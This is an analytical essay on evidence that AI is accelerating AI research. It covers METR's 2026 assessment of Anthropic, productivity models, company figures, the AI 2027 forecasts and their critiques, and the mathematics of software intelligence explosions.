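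Models still don't improve 1.5 times as fast. Experiments need computing power, which AI assistance doesn't supply, and part of each new model's improvement comes from training on more computing power. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its Anthropic study, allows for both with a simple economic model. In Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), researchers' work and the computing power for experiments matter equally, so algorithms improve at a rate that rises with the square root of the work done. If better algorithms account for half of overall progress (her figures imply between half and two-thirds), then

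pace = ½ × √*L* + ½

where *L* is how many times as much work the researchers do as they would without AI. When *L* is 1.54, the pace is 1.12. An eightfold gain in coding speed has become a 12% gain in the speed at which models improve.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic showed them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and headcount, its history of algorithmic efficiency gains, its spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. It withheld some information it considered too sensitive. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did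 not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. They still disagreed, and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

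The main public evidence is METR's estimate that progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI) has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier given a figure of 1.7 in the system card, the technical report published with a model, for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to its inclusion of newer, unreleased models. Three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Nobody outside the company can yet check their scores.

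The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only noise in the scores under one method of analysis. METR also tried other methods, which gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and a result of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores are more misleading. The lower figure is more relevant to when the leading models will reach a milestone, since part of Anthropic's gain may have come from catching up with its competitors.

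METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later period look fast. But some of Anthropic's growth rates had risen again shortly before the study ended, so the full-year average could understate the current pace.

### Well-specified tasks and research as a whole

AECI measures the results of Anthropic's research as higher scores on tasks that are mostly easy to check. It doesn't measure how fast the research goes. A company can raise its scores faster by moving more of its training to such tasks, even if its researchers work no faster. METR gives this focus as one reason its estimate may be too high. METR also has some evidence that AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects, which would make the estimate too low.

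METR learned from interviews that Anthropic's researchers mainly use AI as an assistant. The AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. In METR's estimate, people still run the research, and AI helps them do it faster.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It is more confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Other inputs, such as more staff or more computing power for experiments, could still have contributed. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

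AI progress has sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024. A new training method can therefore speed up progress by itself. The acceleration that METR measured came later, so reasoning models don't obviously explain it, but some newer method might.

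### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are also missing. Readers can therefore examine part of the case for the figure of 1.9, but not the case for the 80%.

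Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day of publication. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly by how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

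His argument is convincing for the techniques themselves. It is weaker for summary figures, such as each training stage's share of the acceleration, although even those could show a competitor where to look.

METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists other disclosures. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. Partway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. None of this gives much reason to doubt the estimate of the pace. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial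 acceleration, so the result did not confirm what the team already believed.

### How much faster the researchers would have to work

Cotra's model can also be used in reverse to calculate how much more researchers must be getting done if AI is raising the overall pace by a given amount. The table below shows the results for METR's central estimate and the two ends of its range. The calculation treats "80% due to AI" as meaning 80% of the increase over the old pace, and again assumes that better algorithms account for half of progress.

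| Overall pace, compared with before | Pace with only AI's share of the increase | Rate of algorithmic progress | Work done by researchers (*L*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 2.6 times | 6.8 times |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 4.2 times | 17.6 times |

METR's range covers very different situations inside the company, though it looks fairly narrow when stated as a pace. At the bottom, researchers get through about twice as much work with AI, as they might with good software and capable assistants. At the centre, they do a week's work in less than a day. If coding took 40% of their time and AI sped up nothing else, they would be at most 1.7 times as productive, even if coding became instant. A gain of 6.8 times is possible only if AI also speeds up nearly everything else they do, including reading, planning and deciding what to try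 next.

Cotra thinks the present figure may be higher still, at around 10. As researchers use up the easier ideas, each improvement takes more work, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to keep the pace doubled. By 10, she means that researchers get as much done in one day as they otherwise would in ten. This is different from giving each researcher ten assistants, since a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done.

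Anthropic's staff gave a similar number in informal Slack polls. Users of the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had given half that figure for Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR considers these polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. In May, METR (2026) had made similar criticisms of a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, including its small sample and the way the company framed the questions.

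The agreement between 10 and 12 adds little evidence, because Cotra derived her number from the doubled pace using assumptions that could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and the staff were guessing.

A productivity multiple also needs a definition before anyone can test it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April, proposes one for an earlier claim that Claude Mythos Preview had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. Under this definition, the claim is true if Anthropic would do equally well with no AI but with technical staff who did four hours' work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The post called the claim very unlikely at the time. By this definition, staff who produce four times as much code may be far less than four times as productive.

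### The companies' own figures

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its own software, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2021 to 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. The 80% figure is even less informative about speed, since Claude's share would rise without saving any time if engineers spent as long checking its code as they would have spent writing it.

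Two other results come closer to measuring research. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May, a rise of 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The gain is useful because a good engineer can spend weeks on this kind of work. But the test sets a fixed goal and measures running time, so it doesn't cover choosing what is worth speeding up. All these figures come from Anthropic, and no outsider has audited them.

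Anthropic's research automation index measures more directly who does the research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and they may not accurately rate how much another model contributed.

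Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. Claude's role has grown fast, but the tasks it took over first were presumably the easiest, and the last few could hold up all the rest. The index also measures how much of the work AI leads, not how fast the work goes. If Claude leads a quarter of the projects and each takes as long as it would have taken a person, the company can run more projects but waits just as long for each result.

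Anthropic has also estimated the overall pace of progress. The exact number matters because the company's framework for managing the risks of its models, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for that pace. According to Cotra's summary, the threshold in the July 2026 version has two conditions. Capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI's automation of research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

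In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) noted that the company had become less confident in that judgment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators.

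METR reviewed both versions and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

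In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. By early November, Anthropic had told prospective investors in its stock-market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's results as showing that Anthropic has already met it.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, so a dispute over whether Anthropic reached the threshold in July or in October is mostly about wording. The two comparisons also use different baselines. METR compares the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic improved faster during some earlier stretch than it did on average in METR's period, the pace could be double by METR's measure and still fall short of double under the policy.

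OpenAI has used a milestone instead of a multiple. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. That month, Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. The milestone therefore describes what the system can do with help, and gives little idea of how often it succeeds on its own. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

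### Records of real tasks at OpenAI and Google

In September, OpenAI also released monthly data for January to July on how often its agents completed research tasks of different lengths. It extended the series in November with a revised method. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it announced Gemini 4 Argon. Naam uses these data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research.

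He finds that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for cases in which researchers set an ambiguous or impossible task, or the agent's tools failed. He then uses scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate what METR's time-horizon chart would predict for models this capable. The predictions are about nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times too long, and about six hours for Google, which is 41 times too long. The original *AI 2027* scenario is off by a factor of more than 100.

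Part of the gap arises because METR used people new to a project, who may take up to ten times as long as an expert on it. Naam accepts this, and adds that both METR and *AI 2027* had warned of such a gap. Even after allowing for the full tenfold difference, the predictions are still about three or four times too long.

The gap is also smaller at 50% success. OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks, so their 50% horizon is probably a little under three hours. If the benchmark horizon at 50% is four times the one at 80%, as it was for Mythos Preview, the predicted horizon is about 35 hours. That is 12 or 13 times too long, and the difference between experts and newcomers could account for most of the gap. Real tasks seem to reduce the agents' reliability more than their ability to complete a long task some of the time.

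A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 20 months if each takes four months. Naam's argument against a date near 2027 therefore relies mainly on his other finding, that OpenAI's real-task horizon at 80% grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* predicts. If that continues, the gap will keep widening and the benchmarks will become less useful for forecasting research.

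Four months is a short period, though, and researchers choose which tasks to give agents. As agents improve, people probably give them vaguer and harder work, so the success rate for tasks of a given length can stay flat even while the agents get better. OpenAI would have to retest its new models on some of the old tasks to separate the effect of harder tasks from that of better agents. Naam's data do have an advantage over METR's tests, because nobody chose the tasks on the basis that a program could score them.

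Kirgis and colleagues tested more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result.

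Two papers are too few to give a success rate, and Anthropic's unreleased models are newer than the two tested. The result is still informative because the agents could do the part of research that benchmarks mostly measure, but their finished work did not satisfy the people who knew the question best. This fits METR's finding that AI at Anthropic mostly assists researchers and doesn't yet replace them.

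### Can both sets of evidence be right?

An AI agent that often fails can still save time. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand, and briefing an agent and checking its work takes 15 minutes. Whenever the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. If the agent succeeds half the time, the researcher spends an average of 15 + 90 = 105 minutes instead of 180, which is 1.7 times as fast. If it succeeds 95% of the time, the average is 24 minutes, which is 7.5 times as fast.

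The first case resembles OpenAI's records. In Cotra's model it would raise the overall pace by about 15%. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so the result is at the bottom of his range. The second case is close to what METR's central estimate requires. The arithmetic leaves out shorter tasks, second attempts and work researchers would never have tried without an agent, which all increase the gain. It also leaves out mistakes researchers miss, which reduce it.

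The likelier explanation is that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research by less than the headline figure suggests. Anthropic's starting point may have been low, scores on checkable tasks may have risen faster than other abilities, and part of the acceleration may have other causes. An overall acceleration of 1.3 to 1.5 times would fit both sets of evidence fairly well, and the lower part of that range is no more than METR allows for. It is also possible that Anthropic's internal models are much more reliable than the agents in OpenAI's records, since they are newer and the evidence that Anthropic redacted might show this. But METR's researchers, who saw that evidence, found that AI could not yet make major contributions to model training on its own, which seems unlikely for a system that succeeds at 95% of three-hour research tasks.

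Even an acceleration of that size would matter if it grew. METR found no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic showed it more. Progress could also slow without a sudden obstacle. If each improvement takes more work than the last, Anthropic's models have to keep making its researchers more productive just to sustain the current pace.

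## Forecast models in which AI speeds up AI research

Better AI speeds up research, but each further improvement takes more research than the last. Forecast models estimate which effect is stronger and how soon it will matter. The best-known ones come from the *AI 2027* team, which has since moved its dates later twice and earlier three times, returning to 2027 in November 2026.

### From coding agents to superintelligence in *AI 2027*

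The scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues follows OpenBrain, a fictional company whose rivals trail it by three to nine months. In mid-2025, AI agents look impressive in demonstrations but often bungle real tasks. OpenBrain then trains a model called Agent-1 with 4 × 10²⁷ calculations, 200 times as many as GPT-4 took. Later agents take over coding by March 2027, and algorithms then improve about four times as fast as they would with people alone. By September the company has a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), and superintelligence follows within months.

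The AI systems at each stage do work needed to reach the next. Agents that write code let researchers run more experiments, but people still decide which ones are worth running. Once AI makes those decisions better than the best researchers, none of the work has to wait for a person.

The AI 2027 scenario is so detailed that parts of it will be wrong, as its authors know. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AIs would develop the particular goals they have in the scenario. The scenario's dates depend on separate numerical forecasts in the appendices.

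Working with the forecasting company FutureSearch, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated in *Timelines Forecast* when the superhuman coder would arrive. One of their two methods, "time-horizon extension", starts from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. The forecasters extended the trend in those measurements until AI could handle the longest coding projects, then moved the date earlier to account for AI's help with research along the way.

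"Benchmarks and gaps" starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering problems. The forecasters estimated when AI would master these problems, then added time for each way a real job is harder. For instance, an engineer at an AI company works in a huge codebase and often has no program to score the result. This method addresses the objection that benchmarks are too tidy. But nobody had measured how long AI would need to close each gap, so the forecasters relied on their own judgment.

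Kokotajlo and colleagues used a different method to estimate the takeoff, meaning the time from superhuman coder to superintelligence. They judged how long each step would take human researchers without AI, then divided by the speed-up they expected from AI. For example, if a step would take people ten years and AI made research 30 times as fast, the step would take four months. Each step also increases the speed-up for the next one, so they forecast that the whole takeoff would take about a year.

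### titotal's critique of the curve

In 2025, a blogger called titotal published the most detailed critique of the timelines forecast. Much of it concerned the accelerating version of the time-horizon trend. If the first doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, almost regardless of where it starts.

Suppose a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours. The table shows how long AI would take to reach that horizon from two very different starting points.

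| Present time horizon | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 57 months | 31 months |
| 1 second | 104 months | 37 months |

On the accelerating curve, an AI that could only manage one-second tasks would reach the goal just six months after one that could manage hour-long tasks. So the forecast depends mostly on the shape of the curve and very little on measurements of present ability. titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's earlier measurements poorly and was chosen with little justification.

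The authors replied that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility. At first they thought the critique wouldn't move their overall median much, but Lifland later conceded that the resulting changes plausibly would. He also apologised for revising the published model in May 2025 without announcing it, which had moved his dates somewhat later. The authors still considered their forecast the best available and challenged critics to produce a better one.

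titotal was right about the mathematics. A model that reaches its target within about three years from almost any starting point can't offer much evidence that the target is near. That doesn't make the date wrong, though. The time horizon has since doubled about every four months, and a steady trend at that pace is enough for some versions of the 2027 forecast. The authors had allowed for a four-month doubling time as a separate possibility.

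### When the feedback loop runs away

The same kind of arithmetic governs what happens once AI does all the research. Suppose the company's stock of chips stays fixed. Let *S* be the efficiency of its software, so that doubling *S* lets the same chips do twice as much AI work. Let *C* be all the research done so far. If

*S* ∝ *C*^*r*

then *r* is the number of times the software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research doubles once.

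For one more doubling of *S*, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before it. But the AI workforce is now twice as productive, because it runs on software that is twice as efficient. The time for each doubling, compared with the last, is therefore

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

When *r* is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and infinitely many doublings take a finite total time. When *r* is below 1, each doubling is slower than the last. The next table assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes four months.

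| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time at which growth becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 40 months | 18 years | never |
| 1 | 1 | 20 months | 40 months | never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 16 months | 25 months | 37 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 11 months | 13 months | 14 months |

Whether runaway growth could come in 2027 depends on how far *r* is above 1, though discussions of the intelligence explosion often focus on whether it is above 1 at all. If AI took over all AI research on 1 January 2027 and *r* were 1.2, runaway growth would come in early 2030. For it to come within a year, *r* would have to be about 2.4.

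The speed of the first doubling matters just as much. At *r* = 1.2, the whole process takes about nine times as long as the first doubling. Software efficiency has lately doubled about every seven months, or grown about tenfold every two years. If full automation immediately made research five times as fast, the first doubling would take about six weeks and the runaway would come after 13 months. A modest *r* can therefore produce a fast takeoff if research speed jumps enough at the start.

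In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines the conditions under which modelled growth heads towards infinity at a definite date. He finds that these conditions are harder to meet than recent economic models suggest. One reason is that the "generation time", the time it takes to go once around the loop, must shrink rapidly towards zero. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

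Suppose that training and testing a new system always takes at least a month. With *r* = 1.2 and a first doubling that takes four months, growth would accelerate for a little over two years and then settle at one doubling a month. That would still multiply software efficiency by about 4,000 each year, so the feedback loop could transform AI within a few years even if growth stopped accelerating.

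### What is known about *r*

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from past data that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI can handle the whole development cycle. Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research behind it has grown. The rate of software improvement is roughly known, at one doubling about every seven months. The growth of research input is less certain, because AI companies publish little about how much research they do and the estimate depends on how one weighs researchers against the computing power for their experiments. If research input doubled every nine months over the same period, *r* was about 1.25, but if it doubled every five months, *r* was about 0.7.

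*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, with 1.2 in the middle. At 0.4, each doubling would take almost three times as long as the last, and the loop would soon fade. At 3.6, a four-month first doubling would lead to runaway growth in about ten months. The data so far don't rule out either value.

Davidson and Houlden expect the explosion to be large but limited, because software can't become more efficient forever. They give it about a 20% chance of packing more than ten years of progress into one year. They note that the result depends heavily on how far software is from its limits and on how much extra research a company gets by running more copies of its AI in parallel.

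### Would a shortage of chips stop the loop?

The derivation above assumes that doubling the AI workforce doubles the pace of research. That may be too optimistic if the number of chips is fixed, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Suppose the pace of research rises with *S*^λ, where λ is at most 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − λ) times as long as the last, so the loop runs away only if λ is greater than 1/*r*.

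Cotra's model of METR's findings gave researchers' work and computing power equal importance. If automation multiplies only the researchers' work, and not the computing power for experiments, λ is ½, and *r* has to exceed 2 for each doubling to take less time than the last. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling would take 26% longer than the last, instead of 11% less time.

Kokotajlo and colleagues defended their takeoff forecast by arguing that smarter researchers get more out of the same chips. They estimated that about half of AI's progress since 2020 came from better algorithms, so if algorithms improved ten times as fast while computing power stayed constant, AI as a whole would still improve five times as fast. This calculation assumes the tenfold gain but doesn't show that researchers could achieve it without ten times as many experiments.

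A better defence is that more efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If each doubling of efficiency lets a company run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, computing power for research effectively grows along with the workforce, and λ goes back to 1. This holds better for ideas that researchers can test on a small model than for ideas that only show their worth in the company's largest training run, which still takes a large share of its chips for weeks or months.

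Copies of the same AI may also hinder each other. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* collects experiments in which many agents work together on hard problems. He finds that extra agents mainly speed up easy or divisible work. On harder problems, the gains shrink quickly and sometimes stop, and they fall far short of what models of the intelligence explosion assume. The data are thin, as he admits, and most come from today's agents, which may coordinate worse than later ones.

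If hardware isn't fixed, a company can also use the money its AI earns to buy more chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives an example in which a chip costs $2 an hour to run but does work worth $20 or even $200. Investment in chip production would rise sharply, and the extra chips would run more AI workers and train better ones. This loop doesn't depend on software doublings getting faster, but factories and power stations take years to build, so it can make rapid growth more likely in the early 2030s without making it much more likely in 2027.

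### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the *AI 2027* models with a single model covering the whole path from coding to superintelligence. The model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute AI would need to automate coding. In the model, automation then sped up research on the way to each later milestone. The changes since *AI 2027* concern more than one milestone.

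| Date | Milestone | Change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland somewhat later | Feedback on the original model |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | 3 to 5 years later than the previous model | AI helps research less before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland's by a similar amount | New evidence, including a time horizon doubling every 4 to 4.5 months |
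| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier | Better modelling, with new methods based on uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | SAR | Lifland's median from about 2030 to 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The December change came mostly from changing the model, while later changes relied more on new observations. The AI Futures Project had come to believe that coding assistants would speed up research less than it had assumed in *AI 2027*. The two models' outputs differ by three to five years, but the forecasters' own medians moved by less. After the change, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. Kokotajlo said things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

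Within four months, he had brought his forecast for the automated coder forward by more than a year, according to the AI Futures Project's April update. The August update barely changed the dates, but the AI Futures Project was more confident in them because they depended less on time horizons. At that point Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than his colleagues, put the chance of a SAR arriving before 2029 at 50%.

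### The November 2026 forecast

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published their new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November, five days after METR's report. Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, all of them now thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, with medians from May to November. They gave top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

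They calculated from METR's report that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. METR had attributed about 80% of a doubling in pace to AI, which on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. In Cotra's model, only half of overall progress comes from better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve 2.4 times as fast to produce that speedup. That would take nearly six times as much research work (2.4²), because algorithms improve only with the square root of the work done. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI doesn't speed up overall progress 1.7-fold until five months later.

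The forecasters then estimated the arrival of a SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's research taste in a straight line at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds to uplift | July or December 2027 |
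| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson that assumes software feedback will run away | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Only the last two methods let further automation speed up research, and most of the others still give 2027. The date for a SAR therefore doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Someone who thinks *r* is below 1 could still accept that date and expect slower progress afterwards.

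Most of the methods use evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. If METR overestimated the acceleration there, several of the dates would shift together. Lifland and colleagues warn that the staff's estimates of their own productivity may be too high. They also think an exponential may grow too slowly for that method, so its errors could go in either direction.

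A different problem with the automation data is that they show no trend in full autonomy, which a SAR needs. Naam writes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that Anthropic's graph shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks, but completing none autonomously. Forecasters can extend the growth of the lower levels of automation and assume that AI will reach full autonomy as it reached the earlier levels.

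The forecasters get the earliest date, February 2027, by running their model many times with different assumptions and discarding every run that doesn't reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. In the typical remaining run, AI already has the research taste of a median human researcher in September. That fits poorly with METR's interviews, in which Anthropic's researchers described AI mainly as an assistant. The forecasters also tried keeping only runs with a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, which gave later dates because growth is slower in those runs than in the others.

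Filtering can also mislead when the observation is doubtful. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Suppose, as an invented example, that the true chance was 4%, and that METR's method would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Out of every 1,000 cases, it would report 32 real speed-ups and 96 false ones, so a reported speed-up would have only a 25% chance of being real.

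The forecasters concluded instead that the observation was roughly right and their model was wrong. They may well be correct, because they had built the model on limited evidence and METR's staff had seen data that no one else outside Anthropic had. But they looked for the fault and reached no strong conclusion about what it was. They also described their analysis as highly preliminary and published it quickly because they considered the subject urgent. Their forecasts moved by up to three years because of one partly redacted report, and could move back just as quickly if Anthropic's promised analysis gives a lower figure.

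Zvi agrees with the direction of the change and puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%. Unless someone tries to slow progress down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. He thinks people who made large updates in November should have made most of them months earlier, since the companies had already been describing the same acceleration.

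Other readers of METR's report doubt that AI caused the acceleration. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, reports two of their objections: that Anthropic had removed too much of the evidence for outsiders to check, and that the company's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR was fairly confident that computing power for training was not the cause, but less sure about computing power for experiments.

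### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Naam made the main opposing calculation in September 2026, before METR's report. He estimated that AI's feedback on its own development would have to be about 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself. He expects AI to do AI research autonomously at some point, and to outperform humans in fields such as formal mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. But he doesn't expect a runaway to broad superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough, because each step of the feedback loop has diminishing returns, which would remain even if AI did all the research.

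A simple version of the loop makes it possible to compare his estimate with METR's. Let *f* be the share of any gain in AI that comes back as a further gain, because better AI does more research. An initial gain of 1 then leads to a total gain of

1 + *f* + *f*² + … = 1 / (1 − *f*)

as long as *f* is below 1. At 1, the loop sustains itself. If Naam's loop strength corresponds to *f*, a loop that needs to be 5 to 10 times as strong has an *f* of 0.1 to 0.2 today. AI would then be making progress about 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast as it would be without feedback.

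A speed-up of 1.7 would mean that *f* is about 0.41, and the loop would have to be only 2.4 times as strong. At the bottom of METR's range, where the overall pace is 1.3 times the old one and AI accounts for a factor of 1.24, *f* is about 0.19, which agrees with Naam. So the dispute over the strength of the loop is largely a dispute over how much AI is speeding up research now. The evidence from OpenAI's and Google's real tasks favours a figure closer to Naam's than to the AI Futures Project's.

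Even an accurate value of *f* for 2026 wouldn't settle whether an explosion is coming. People still do much of the research, and better software doesn't multiply their work. As AI takes over more tasks, more of each gain feeds back into research, so *f* should rise. Naam replies that returns would still diminish under full automation, and he could be right if λ is low or good ideas are getting much harder to find. But his measurements come from research that people still lead, and full automation is the condition under which *r* matters. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR discussed a new economic model of the same threshold, the point at which feedback is strong enough to sustain acceleration.

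Naam and the AI Futures Project disagree less about the SAR than the headlines suggest. His loop estimate mostly concerns what happens after AI takes over research. His stronger evidence against a SAR in 2027 is that agents are still unreliable at real research tasks. In OpenAI's data for January to July, agents needed human intervention or failed on 14% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. An AI that runs a research programme has to complete many such tasks in sequence. If each of ten steps succeeds 86% of the time and mistakes can't be corrected, all ten succeed only 22% of the time. Agents that notice and repair their errors would do much better.

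### What the 2026 pauses do to the forecasts

All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but the exact condition has changed. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no government or self-imposed slowdown, no large catastrophe and no significant supply chain disruption. The November 2026 forecast excludes only a "substantial" deliberate slowdown.

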